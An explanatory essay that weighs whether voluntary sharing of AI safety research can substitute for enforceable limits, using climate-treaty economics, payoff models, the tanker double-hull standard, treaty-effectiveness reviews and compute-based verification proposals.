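# Can voluntary research cooperation replace enforceable limits on risky technologies?

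## What is being compared

States and companies that compete over a dangerous technology can work together to make it safer in two broad ways. They can share what they learn about safety, or they can accept limits on what they build and use. Suppose two rivals developing advanced AI models exchange a method for testing whether a model is safe. Both know more than before, but each is still free to release a model that fails the test. Now suppose they instead agree that neither will release such a model. Inspectors visit both, and a rival that breaks the rule loses its supply of computer chips. Under this agreement, each gives up some freedom and can find out whether the other has done the same.

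The US-China dialogue on AI resembles voluntary research cooperation. The two governments agreed to hold it in September 2026, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected them to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The arrangement would not restrain AI development on either side and has no means of verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, is much closer to enforceable limits. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, the economist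 Barrett (1998) points to its trade sanctions between members and non-members, which make it costly for a country to stay outside.

Research pooling is the voluntary sharing of safety research, methods, test results or funding, with no duty to limit deployment. For example, Kitson (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reported in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that OpenAI has been working on safety with its main competitors, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. An enforceable limit is a restriction on building or deploying a technology that others can penalize a developer for breaching, and whose breach they can detect. A company that holds back its own product out of caution is not under an enforceable limit, since it can change its mind without penalty.

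Voluntary research cooperation and enforceable limits are both supposed to lower catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm to whole societies, as from a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. For AI, Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces a statement by a group of scientists who met in Venice in 2024, which named loss of human control and malicious use as the routes to such an outcome. Limiting the question to catastrophic risk matters because a shared testing method might reduce the number of biased or mistaken answers AI systems give without changing the chance of catastrophe.

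### Binding and enforceable rules

People often use "binding" and "enforceable" interchangeably. A binding rule is one that a party is legally obliged to follow, whether or not there is a penalty for breaking it. The standard example is the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, a treaty that requires each member to put forward a new emissions target every five years and to report on progress. *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (Bodansky, 2016) explains that the treaty does not require anyone to meet the target and has no means of enforcing even the duties it does create. Bodansky finds the confusion even among specialists. A former president of the American Society of International Law wrote that treaties must contain enforceable rules, and concluded that Paris was a statement of good intentions.

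A limit can also be enforced without being legally binding. Bodansky cites the Pelly Amendment, a US law that provides for trade sanctions against states that weaken an international conservation programme, even if they have broken no law. Whether a limit is legally binding therefore doesn't determine whether ignoring it has serious consequences.

Whether an agreement is legally binding may still matter. States tend to judge a broken treaty more harshly than a broken political promise, so breaking a treaty does more damage to a state's reputation. But governments that fear a legal commitment may refuse to join or promise less, and Bodansky reports that empirical studies have not settled which effect is larger.

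A looser use of "binding" has appeared in AI policy. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* applies the term to a White House accord on AI safety that six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed on 29 September 2026. The commitments are voluntary, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83*. In December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and said that they would aim to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor could make a breach easier to detect, but none of the milestones carries a penalty for one, so the accord is neither legally binding nor enforceable. An unwritten promise is weaker still, because it would be hard to say what counts as a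 breach. Bessent has said that the American and Chinese presidents agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks.

### Four combinations

Rivals can have both pooled research and enforceable limits, either one alone, or neither. With neither, each develops and deploys the technology as it sees fit. The American and Chinese governments propose to pool research without a limit. Two states could also have a limit without pooled research, for example by banning a type of weapon and inspecting each other's factories while exchanging no scientific results.

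*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2024) describes an AI Safety Project that would bring leading researchers together and give them computing resources. It separately describes a governance organisation that would set standards and might monitor compliance, though monitoring becomes enforcement only when violators face consequences. Governments could found either body without the other, or run both.

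Whether voluntary research cooperation can replace enforceable limits depends on how research alone compares with arrangements that include a limit. A case in which research and a limit worked well together does not answer this question, because the limit may have produced most of the benefit.

### Public goods and free riding

Limits on dangerous technologies are hard to agree on because a state benefits from a low risk of catastrophe whether or not it helped to bring it about. Economists have studied this problem for decades in public goods, which people cannot easily be kept from enjoying and which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give a stable climate as an example. They contrast it with ocean fish, which are open to all but run out, and with academic journals, which do not run out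 but can be closed to non-subscribers.

That invites free riding, which means contributing nothing while benefiting from others' restraint or spending. For example, suppose ten identical states each choose whether to show restraint. A state that does loses 3 but gives all ten states, itself included, a benefit of 1. If *z* states show restraint, each of them gets *z* − 3 and each of the others gets *z*.

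| Other states that show restraint | Payoff to a state that does not | Payoff to a state that does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 7 |

Each state gets 7 if all ten act and 0 if none does, so every state prefers the first outcome. Yet in every row, a state gets 2 more by not acting. Because the states cannot bind one another to act, none of them does.

In this example, which is a case of the model in Barrett, only four of the ten states would stay in a treaty that no outside power can enforce. Each of the four members gets 1. If one leaves, the remaining three would get 0 from restraint, no more than if they gave it up, so the treaty collapses and the leaver also gets 0. The threat of collapse therefore keeps all four in. A treaty with five members would not hold, because if one leaves, the other four still gain by continuing, and the leaver's payoff rises from 2 to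 4. When four states show restraint and six free-ride, the ten together get 28, compared with 70 under full restraint.

If the penalty for staying out were more than 2, every state would prefer to join, and all ten would. But treaties between states have no third party above them to impose a penalty. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) treats this as an essential feature of environmental agreements. The members must therefore impose the penalty themselves, and they must still want to do so when a state stays out.

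Refusing to join a treaty is a different problem from joining and then cheating. International law requires states to keep the treaties they sign, but doesn't require them to sign. Barrett finds that refusal is harder to deter than cheating. The worst a cheating state can do is act as if it had left the treaty, so a threat strong enough to keep members from leaving also deters them from cheating. However, he assumes that states can see what the others are doing. If a state can cheat in secret, detecting it is a separate problem.

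The example also leaves out cases in which self-interest favours restraint. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes one such case. If everyone knows exactly where the threshold for catastrophe lies, and a few large states together can keep the world from crossing it, each of them has good reason to act once it is confident that the others will. The paper reports that when the threshold is uncertain, the incentive to free-ride returns and cooperation in experiments becomes unlikely. Some reluctance also comes from distrust. In *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, Barrett observes that a country may be willing to cut its emissions but hold back because it lacks assurance that others will cut theirs.

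### Why knowledge is easier to share than restraint

Safety knowledge is a public good too, and a more convenient one. The economic historian David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*, borrows Thomas Jefferson's image of a person who lights a candle from another's without dimming it. Teaching someone to use an idea may be expensive, but they can then reuse it at no further cost to anyone. Secrecy is also difficult to maintain, because competitors who see a result that nobody else can produce learn that a method exists, which is a step towards producing the result themselves.

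If a safety method costs 3 to develop and is worth 1 to each of the ten states, the 3 has to be paid only once. Four states could split the cost at 0.75 each and still gain 0.25 each, and the other six would get the whole method as well. Restraint by all ten costs 30, and each state has to pay its own share and keep paying for as long as the restraint lasts. If only four states show restraint, they supply four tenths of what ten would.

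Every state would still rather free ride and let others pay for the research. Some safety knowledge is also awkward to share with a rival. Blomquist and colleagues think that testing protocols, incident response procedures and shutdown mechanisms can be separated fairly cleanly from work that makes AI more powerful. Research on making systems reliable cannot be separated as cleanly, because a more reliable system is also more useful. A government may refuse to share such work for the same reason it would refuse to share a weapon design.

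The larger difficulty is that a method protects people only if developers use it. If it makes their product slower or more expensive, adopting it imposes the burden that research seemed to avoid.

### What "substitute" has to mean

Research pooling is a substitute for a limit only if, on its own, it reduces catastrophic risk as much as the limit would have. Suppose that shared research gives each of the ten states 2 units of protection and changes nothing else. That is worth having, especially if the research is cheap, but it is too little to make pooling a substitute. Restraint by all ten would give each state 10 units, and even the treaty of four gives 4.

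Which of those two figures to use for comparison depends on what states could achieve. It would be unfair to compare research with a perfect limit that no one could enforce, or to compare the best imaginable research with the weakest treaty on record.

Research might also change the cost of restraint. If a safer method cut that cost from 3 to 0.5, each state would gain by acting alone, and all ten would do so without a treaty or penalty. Research would then fully replace the limit. A smaller cut in cost can reduce protection. At a cost of 1.5, no state acts alone, and the formula in Barrett gives a stable treaty of two states instead of four. Two states are now enough to gain from joint restraint, so a third can leave without the treaty collapsing. Protection therefore falls from 4 units to 2. These numbers are not a forecast, because real states differ and can adopt partial restraint, but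 the example illustrates how research can lower the cost of restraint somewhat without replacing even part of a limit.

### Three answers

Some argue that research can replace limits because developers will choose the safe way of building something without being told to, once it is also cheap and effective. Others hold that only enforceable limits work, because knowledge gives developers more options but leaves the reward for ignoring the safe one unchanged. A third group sees research as preparation for limits, since rivals who share tests and know each other's experts may find it easier to write a rule precise enough to enforce.

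Much of the disagreement is about facts. One is whether developers will come to prefer the safe method, which depends on the safety tax, or what they lose in cost, speed or performance by using it. Another is whether developers will keep the gains in safety or use them to move faster. Moving faster would be an example of what economists call risk compensation, taking more risk because an activity has become safer, and it could cancel the benefit of research that everyone adopts. A third is whether developers will keep their promises under competition. If they do, penalties add little, but if they break them as soon as a rival pulls ahead, voluntary cooperation will fail when it is most needed.

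The last question is whether one non-participant can undo the others' efforts. In the ten-state example, every state's restraint counts equally, so nine states acting together secure nine tenths of the protection. If safety instead depends on the weakest link, a single reckless developer can cause the catastrophe, and the restraint of the other nine may achieve almost nothing. If it depends on the best shot, one contributor's breakthrough could protect all ten.

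## The case that shared research can make limits unnecessary

If research makes the safe way of doing something cheaper or better than the dangerous way, people will switch without being required to. Barrett (2009), in *The Coming Global Climate–Technology Revolution*, gives the example of Google, which hoped to produce renewable energy for less than the cost of coal. If companies like it had succeeded quickly, markets would have achieved much of what a climate treaty is meant to achieve. Barrett thought breakthroughs in wind and solar power would probably need a sizeable carbon price as well. Prices for solar panels, wind turbines and batteries have since fallen, as Barrett (2022) noted.

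Most of the difficulties with limits disappear once the safe option is the better one. A country that refuses to sign a treaty will still buy the safe technology because it is cheaper. Nobody needs inspectors, because a company that secretly used the dangerous method would only raise its own costs. Rival governments don't have to trust each other, and a new government has no reason to undo what the last one did.

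The safe method can also reach developers whom no treaty covers, which may be the best argument for research in the case of AI. A limit accepted by today's frontier developers does not bind a company founded next year, but a new company will usually copy whatever method works best. This argument assumes that developers won't respond to a safer method by taking more risk.

### The safety tax

Whether developers switch depends on the size of the safety tax, which AI researchers often call the alignment tax. The cost of carbon capture is almost entirely safety tax. A power plant that captures its carbon dioxide and stores it underground sells the same electricity as before, and the estimates Barrett collected put the extra cost at $25 to $90 per tonne. Wind power was already worth building on a small scale without a price on carbon, so its safety tax was zero or negative.

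AI safety methods vary in the same way. Suppose a company runs a second model to check everything its main model does. The checks use computing power and slow down every answer, and customers may never notice the benefit. A company in close competition would be tempted to skip them.

Training on human feedback had the opposite effect. People compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the technique to get AI systems to do what people want, and companies adopted it because it also made their chatbots much more useful. Blomquist and colleagues see this overlap between safety and usefulness as an obstacle to sharing research with a rival. But the overlap also helps adoption, since a developer that obtains the method will want to use it.

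A popular safety method can still address only part of the danger. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully may lower the risk that people lose control of it, but it does little to prevent malicious use, where the person giving the instructions is the problem. A safe option can also become less competitive with the dangerous one. Barrett points out that as clean energy replaces fossil fuels, the price of fossil fuels falls, which makes further investment in clean energy less attractive. In AI, a safe method that performs as well as this year's best models may fall behind next year's.

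The tax doesn't have to fall to zero, because a developer also suffers if things go wrong and will accept a small one. How much it will accept depends on its own share of the harm. A large state would bear a good part of the damage from a global catastrophe, and a company's owners would bear far less, so a company may reject a tax that a government would accept.

### Barrett's objection and the reply to it

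Barrett examined this question for climate technology in *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies* (2006). His answer was mostly negative, according to the summary by Hoel and de Zeeuw in *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?* (2009). He assumed that a certain amount of research produces a technology that each country can then adopt at a fixed cost. Countries may well pay for the research. But if adoption costs a country more than it gains from its own adoption, it will wait for others to adopt, and so will they. Countries therefore free-ride on adoption even after they have funded the research. The exception is a technology with increasing returns, which becomes more worthwhile to each user as others adopt it.

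Hoel and de Zeeuw replied that more research can lower the cost of adoption. In their model, *N* identical countries each decide first how much to spend on research, and then whether to adopt the new technology. Each time a country adopts, every country gains 1, including the adopter. Adoption costs *c*(*M*), which falls as the countries' total research spending, *M*, rises.

A country acting for itself adopts only if the adoption cost is no more than 1, since 1 is all it gains from its own adoption. So the countries need enough research to bring the adoption cost, *c*(*M*), down to 1. If all *N* countries then adopt, each gains *N* and pays 1, for a combined net gain of *N*(*N* − 1). If the research costs no more than this total, which is 90 for ten countries, they can share its cost equally and none of them loses.

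In this model, no country gains by leaving the research to others, because every contribution is decisive. If a single country cuts its share, the total falls short, the cost of adoption stays above 1 and nobody adopts. That country saves a little on research but loses everything it would have gained from the technology.

There is also an equilibrium with no research at all. If no other country is paying, one contribution is too small to make a difference, so each country does best to give nothing. Which outcome occurs depends on what the countries expect of each other. Even without penalties, an agreement on who pays what can move them from the equilibrium with no research to the one in which they all adopt. Once they believe in the agreement, each has a reason to keep its promise.

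But this reason to contribute weakens when countries are less sure how much research is needed. Hoel and de Zeeuw leave uncertainty out of their model, so every country knows how much is enough. If nobody knows, a country can cut its contribution and hope the total will still be enough, much as uncertainty about a climate threshold brings back free riding. No one knows today how much research would make advanced AI safe at an acceptable cost, or whether any amount would.

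### Two cases with ten countries

Two examples, which use Hoel and de Zeeuw's equations with invented numbers, show how much depends on the way research lowers the cost of adoption. In both, adoption costs 3 before any research. In the first, the cost is 3e^(−*M*/20), which approaches zero as research increases. In the second, it is 1.2 + 1.8e^(−*M*/5), which never falls below 1.2. "Enforced adoption" means that all ten countries must adopt, and that they choose the amount of research that leaves them best off.

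| | Cost can fall to zero | Cost cannot fall below 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Research when countries act separately | 22 | 0 |
| Gain per country | 6.8 | 0 |
| Research with enforced adoption | 8.1 | 6.4 |
| Cost of adopting at that point | 2 | 1.7 |
| Gain per country | 7.2 | 7.7 |

Where the adoption cost can fall to zero, it reaches 1 when total research spending *M* is 20 ln 3, or about 22, well under the ceiling of 90. Each of the ten countries pays 2.2 for research and 1 for adoption, and gains 10 from the ten adoptions, for a net gain of 6.8. No country would fund the research alone, because it would pay 22 for research that is worth 9 to it.

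Enforced adoption raises the gain to only 7.2. It lets the countries stop research at about 8, when adoption still costs 2, because they no longer have to make adoption cheap enough for everyone to choose it freely. When they act separately, they spend almost three times as much on research but need no inspectors or penalties. Research makes the limit unnecessary here, and the countries are better off without it if enforcing it costs each of them more than 0.4.

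If the cost of adoption cannot fall below 1.2, no amount of research will lead countries to adopt voluntarily, because even the lowest cost is more than a country gains from its own adoption. The difference is only 0.2, but it means that countries acting separately do no research and adopt nothing. If all ten adopted, each would gain 10 before costs, and enforced adoption would give each of them 7.7.

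A treaty that countries could stay out of would be a little better than no treaty. By Hoel and de Zeeuw's reasoning, it would have three members, who would gain almost nothing, while the seven outsiders would gain 3 each.

Early progress is a poor guide to whether voluntary adoption will eventually work. After 5 units of research, adoption costs about 1.9 in the case where voluntary adoption is impossible and about 2.3 in the case where it eventually works. Adoption continues to cost less in the impossible case until research passes about 17 units. A rapid fall in the safety tax on AI would therefore be good news, but it would not show that developers will soon adopt the safer methods by choice, because that depends on where the tax stops falling.

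### What a treaty still adds

Hoel and de Zeeuw did not conclude that research makes treaties pointless. Their numerical example has twenty countries because the twenty largest emitters (counting the EU as one) produced 88 per cent of carbon emissions from energy use in 2005. Adopting the technology costs each country 225/*M*, where *M* is total research spending. Acting separately, the countries spend 225 on research and gain 7.75 each. At best, they could gain 13.29 each by spending only 67, so countries that rely on voluntary adoption overspend heavily on research.

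The largest stable treaty in this example has sixteen members, who gain 8.5 each. The four outsiders gain 16 each without adopting, and the average over all twenty countries is 10. Members stay because if one left, the other fifteen would do better to dissolve the treaty and return to voluntary research, and the country that quit would gain 7.75 instead of 8.5. Research that could work on its own therefore also makes a larger treaty possible. Without that voluntary outcome to fall back on, the stable treaty would have ten members and the average gain would be only 5.26.

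That treaty still has to bind its members after the research is done, or they will back out. Once they have paid for the research, adoption costs each member 3.75. If all sixteen adopt, each gains a net 12.25 from then on, but a member that doesn't adopt while the other fifteen do gains 15.

For AI, there may be a reason to prefer the voluntary outcome even though its average gain is lower. All twenty countries adopt the technology when research has made it cheap enough, whereas four do not adopt it under the treaty. With carbon emissions, those four countries do limited harm. But if a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe, a treaty with four countries outside it might protect nobody, and the extra research would be worth funding. This argument depends on Hoel and de Zeeuw's assumption that the countries are identical. Real developers face different safety taxes, so research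 would have to go far enough to persuade the one with the most to lose by switching.

### Which research gets funded

In the model, countries pay for research because they expect everyone to use the results. Barrett uses the same link to explain why governments have spent so little on climate research. Countries have an incentive to free ride on any basic knowledge, but climate research has a further problem. A method for cutting emissions is worth little unless countries use it, and without an effective treaty they have weak incentives to do so. The international initiatives that existed in 2009, such as a forum on carbon capture with 21 member countries, coordinated national programmes but did not increase funding.

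Nuclear fusion has attracted more research cooperation than carbon capture. China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are jointly paying for an experimental reactor in France. Barrett (2008) explains in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that fusion would give each of them a new source of energy even if the climate were not changing, while the incentives to develop carbon capture are much weaker.

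Voluntary funding therefore tends to favour technologies that countries would want anyway. If AI developers behave similarly, they will readily pool work that makes their models more reliable for customers. They will have less reason to fund methods that make models safer but slower, because they expect their competitors not to use them, even though these are the methods whose performance penalty most needs reducing.

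Several economists have modelled agreements that cover research alone. In 2001 Barrett, among others, proposed that countries cooperate on developing and spreading climate technology instead of on cutting emissions. Buchner and Carraro (2004) examined this proposal in *Economic and environmental effectiveness of a technology-based climate protocol*. The Asia-Pacific Partnership, a group of governments that included the United States and China, took a similar approach soon afterwards. Supporters of the idea reasoned that countries have much less incentive to free ride on technology cooperation than on emission cuts.

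Buchner and Carraro tested this in a simulation in which technology improves in response to investment and policy, and one country's advances spill over to others. A self-enforcing agreement, which holds together without outside compulsion, was more likely to emerge on technology than on emission cuts. But without a commitment to control emissions, technology cooperation might not reduce greenhouse gas concentrations enough. Both results are probably due in part to how little the agreement required, since members shared better technology but each still decided how much to emit.

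El-Sayed and Rubio (2014), in *Sharing R&D Investments in Cleaner Technologies to Mitigate Climate Change*, found a similar trade-off between membership and results. In their model, countries decide whether to join a research agreement, members plan their research together, and then every country sets its own emissions. At most six countries join, and the number falls to three as members share less information. If members form a full research joint venture, every country is willing to join, but the agreement achieves very little.

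In *Sharing R&D Investments in Breakthrough Technologies to Control Climate Change*, Rubio models a more powerful technology, one that eliminates a country's emissions entirely. An agreement among all countries is then stable if climate damage is severe enough to justify the investment and research results do not leak much to others. Leaks presumably matter because a country that gets the results anyway has little reason to join and pay.

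This condition creates a problem for AI safety. A club of developers could attract members by sharing its methods only with them, but developers outside the club, who may be the most likely to cause an accident, would then go without. Publishing the methods protects more people but gives each developer less reason to help fund new ones.

### Standards that spread by themselves

Under the exception that Barrett allowed in 2006, the safe technology can be expensive at first. Barrett describes two technologies, a cheap one that pollutes and a more expensive one that does not. Suppose network effects make the clean one very expensive to use when few others use it. A country then has two reasons not to switch alone, the usual temptation to free ride and the high cost of going first. But once enough countries have switched, the cost may fall so far that the rest follow despite the temptation to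 free ride.

For example, suppose that each of ten countries gains 1 from its own switch to a new technology, and that switching costs 3, less 0.3 for every other country that has switched. A country will not switch when six others have, because the cost is 1.2, but it will when seven have, because the cost falls to 0.9. The remaining countries then follow, and once all ten have switched, the technology costs each of them only 0.3, so none wants to go back. The first seven need some other reason to switch, because the cost exceeds their gain, but after that nobody has to enforce anything.

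That first step can be hard. Barrett's 2009 article gives the example of hydrogen cars. Few people will buy them until they can refuel easily, and energy companies won't build filling stations until there are cars to fill. Plug-in hybrids avoid this problem because they can also run on petrol from existing stations. As more people drive them, building charging points becomes worthwhile, which later makes fully electric cars more practical. A safety method that works with developers' existing models and software would have a similar advantage over one that required them all to start again.

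Barrett gives oil tanker design as an example of a standard that has already spread. The standard first required ships to carry oil and ballast water in separate tanks, and later to have double hulls. He credits network effects with helping to transform the industry. If a major port admits only tankers of the new design, owners who trade there have a reason to order them. As these ships become common, another port can set the same rule with less fear of losing business, and the owner of an old ship has fewer places to send it.

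Shippers did not start this process on their own, though. A committee of the US National Academies traces the international standards to large oil spills, such as the one from the *Torrey Canyon* off the Scilly Isles in 1967. Governments, shipbuilding experts and the industry then worked through the International Maritime Organization, a UN agency, to write rules on tanker design, including where ballast tanks go. According to Counsel Stack's *46 U.S.C. Chapter 37*, American law also requires separate ballast tanks on large new crude oil tankers.

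The adoption of double hulls depended even more on compulsion. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, every new tanker ordered after June of that year needed a double hull to call at American ports, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Tanker Industry Progressing in Clearing Up Operations*. The National Academies projected that the share of the world's tanker fleet able to call there would fall sharply in 2015, when an exemption for ships unloading offshore would end.

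The tanker standard spread because ports enforced it, without a world authority to impose it. Port officials can check how a ship is built and turn it away, and the owner then loses the trade. Network effects made more ports willing to set such a rule and made it cheaper for owners to comply. Something similar could happen in AI if a large market admitted only models that had passed a safety test. Developers who wanted to sell there would build their models to pass it, and other governments could then easily adopt the same test. The test would have much less effect on developers who did not need to sell in that market, such as a military laboratory or a group that gives its model away.

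## The case that limits must be enforceable

Port officials made the tanker standard work by turning away ships that didn't meet it. Supporters of enforceable limits think other dangerous technologies need similar enforcement whenever the safe method stays more expensive than the dangerous one.

Barrett set out the argument in 2008 to explain why climate treaties had achieved so little. An effective treaty has to attract broad membership, get its members to comply, and require them to change their behaviour substantially. Meeting one or two of these conditions is easy. Almost every country had joined the UN's framework convention on climate change, and all members complied, but it did not require them to cut emissions.

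Barrett also observed that trying to fix one of these problems usually moves the free riding somewhere else. In the ten-state example, a state that shows restraint loses 3 and gives every state, including itself, 1. If a treaty adds a penalty of 5 for breaking it, nobody cheats, because a member would gain only 2 by cheating. But a state can stay outside the treaty and benefit from the others' restraint without risking the penalty. If the members then penalize outsiders too, all ten will join, but a state that doubts it can keep its promise, perhaps because an election is coming, will insist on a weaker promise first. If the ten settle for a tenth of the restraint, the treaty has full membership and perfect compliance, but each state gains only 0.7 instead of 7.

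The penalty also has to come from someone other than the offender. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a country that exceeded its emission limit was supposed to make deeper cuts in the next period, but it could demand a generous limit for that period before agreeing to take part.

### The steel tariffs

Barrett's example of enforcement that works comes from trade. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and the European Union complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). A WTO panel found that the tariffs broke the organization's rules, and an appeals panel agreed, but the United States kept them. WTO rules then allowed the EU to impose tariffs of its own to offset the effect. The EU chose politically sensitive products such as citrus fruit from Florida, a battleground in the disputed 2000 presidential election. It planned to start in December 2003,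 less than a year before the next presidential election. Shortly before that date, President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs, so the EU did not impose its own.

In Barrett's account, the threat was credible because the EU's tariffs would have hurt only the United States, so no other member had a reason to object. The United States did not consider leaving the WTO to escape the tariffs, because it would have risked losing the low trade barriers that members give each other.

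Even so, the United States had broken the rules from 2002 until late 2003. Barrett suspects that it found breaking them worthwhile because the process took so long. Steel producers can recover from a delay of that length. A dangerous AI model might do its damage within weeks, or someone might copy it, and a later penalty would not retrieve the copies. A limit on AI would therefore have to work mostly before release.

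Trade agreements are also unusually easy to enforce, because one country can withdraw a benefit from another without affecting anyone else. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts this exchange of concessions with disarmament, where every state has an interest in all the others complying and independent inspection matters more. If one country released a dangerous model, its rival could hardly respond by releasing another, and would have to withhold something else, such as computer chips or access to its market.

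That kind of penalty can backfire. A country that stops selling chips loses the income, and Barrett warned that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe. Countries may also disagree about who has the right to impose them, and a penalty that looks unfair can start a trade war. He proposed dividing the climate problem into smaller agreements, each with a penalty that its members would want to apply. He thought aluminium was a good candidate because twelve countries made 82 per cent of it and members would be glad to stop outsiders from undercutting them.

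### What treaties have achieved

A single trade dispute cannot show whether enforcement generally makes treaties work better. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed research on many treaties in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, as Hoffman recounted for Democracy Without Borders, and found 224 studies of treaties' effects. They then combined the results of the 82 higher-quality studies, converting them to a common statistical scale because the studies had measured things as different as trade flows and child labour.

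Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their drafters intended. The team found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Within those five areas, it compared provisions for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. According to Poirier and Hoffman's summary in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, only enforcement was linked to better results. They conclude that, outside trade and finance, a new treaty without enforcement is unlikely to be worth the effort.

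Enforcement here means a court, committee or other legal authority can impose a specific consequence, as Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?* Examples include financial sanctions and expulsion from a treaty body. If the finding carries over to AI, it counts against agreements that rely on reporting and oversight alone.

Before they had results, the researchers planned to compare enforcement mechanisms, according to their published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. They are therefore less likely to have picked out a chance pattern. However, the protocol counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, while Poirier's later description covers only formal consequences, so the comparison they made may differ slightly from the one they planned.

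A bigger problem is that states choose which treaties to sign. Governments that already intend to change may be the most willing to accept penalties, in which case a treaty with penalties would look effective even if the penalties did nothing. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) accepts that this selection bias exists but argues that a treaty can both attract willing governments and change what they do. Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results in the review, including an association with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic reward because they face few consequences for ignoring them.

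Two other findings fit the case for enforcement less well. Studies found that treaties had larger effects when they were signed than when they were ratified or took legal force, although penalties can normally apply only once a treaty is in force. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave. Trade treaties may also succeed more because of the direct benefits members get from each other than because of the treaties' courts.

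The review therefore provides moderate evidence that enforcement helps, and weaker evidence that nothing else does. Some treaties may have shown no effect only because nobody has studied them well enough. Treaties negotiated by fewer than about five countries seemed to have more impact, which may be the most encouraging result for AI, since only a few countries train the most capable models.

### Why safety research needs time

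The hope that research will make limits unnecessary depends on researchers having time to finish it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether they will. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. A country races to AGI when it puts building it first above everything else, including safety.

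One argument for enforceable limits uses a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. At any moment, a developer can safely handle AI up to some level of capability, and safety research raises that level. Other research makes the developer's models more capable. The developer is safe as long as its models stay below the level it can handle. Tests can warn that a model is about to exceed that level, but the warning is worth little if competition makes it impossible for the developer to stop. The same would be true of tests that rival governments shared with each other.

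Speed also reduces how much researchers can learn. Suppose a new generation of models arrives every year, and safety researchers need nine months with each one to learn how to control it. If racing doubles the pace, they have only six months before the next generation replaces it. They may also have fewer colleagues and less computing power, because companies under pressure will move both to making their models more capable. In 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured. It disbanded the team in 2024, reportedly without having kept the promise.

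Supporters of racing reply that safety research needs advanced models. Researchers can't be sure that a method that works on a weak model will work on a strong one, and stronger models may eventually do much of the research. This is a good argument against permanently stopping AI development at a low level, but a weaker one against slowing it down, because researchers would still get each new model, though later, and would have more time to study it before the next one. A limit could also apply only to release, so that researchers could study a model in the laboratory before anyone was allowed to sell it.

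None of this would require enforcement if countries could be persuaded that racing is against their interests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to persuade them. At one stage of their argument, they give a country these payoffs:

| | Rival does not race | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country does not race | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 1 |

They say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy here, because a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. But racing is never worse in this table, and it is better if the rival races, so even a small doubt about the rival makes racing the better choice. If a country thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival will race, its expected payoff is 2.7 from holding back and 2.8 from racing.

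Their stronger point is that racing makes the rival more likely to race as well. If it raises that chance from 10 to 50 per cent, the expected payoff from racing falls to 2, and holding back is clearly better. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers. A country has a reason to hold back if it believes it can influence its rival, but not if it thinks the rival has already decided. Inspections and penalties help in both cases, because they give each side evidence about the other and make racing less rewarding.

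### What inspectors could check

The main objection to all this is that an enforceable limit on AI may be impossible.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals researchers had made since 2023. Most start with compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and advanced training takes large numbers of specialized chips. Chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so governments can count and withhold them, much as Barrett hoped to do with aluminium.

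Governments could start by requiring chip makers to report their sales. Companies that rent out computing power could check their customers' identities, as banks do, and report how much each customer uses. Customs and financial records would show where chips had gone, while satellites, infrared cameras and electricity use could reveal undeclared data centres. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible of these methods, followed by remote sensing and then on-site inspections. Chips that report their own location or refuse to run in unauthorized clusters would be the hardest to introduce, because they need more research and governments might have to modify or phase out the chips already in use.

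These methods can show that someone has the means to train an advanced model, but satellite images can't show whether the chips in a building are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors need records from the operator or access to the machines to find out. Auditors could then examine the model, the company's defences against theft and how it manages risk. Other dangerous industries already have audits of security and management. US nuclear power plants, for example, undergo cybersecurity inspections.

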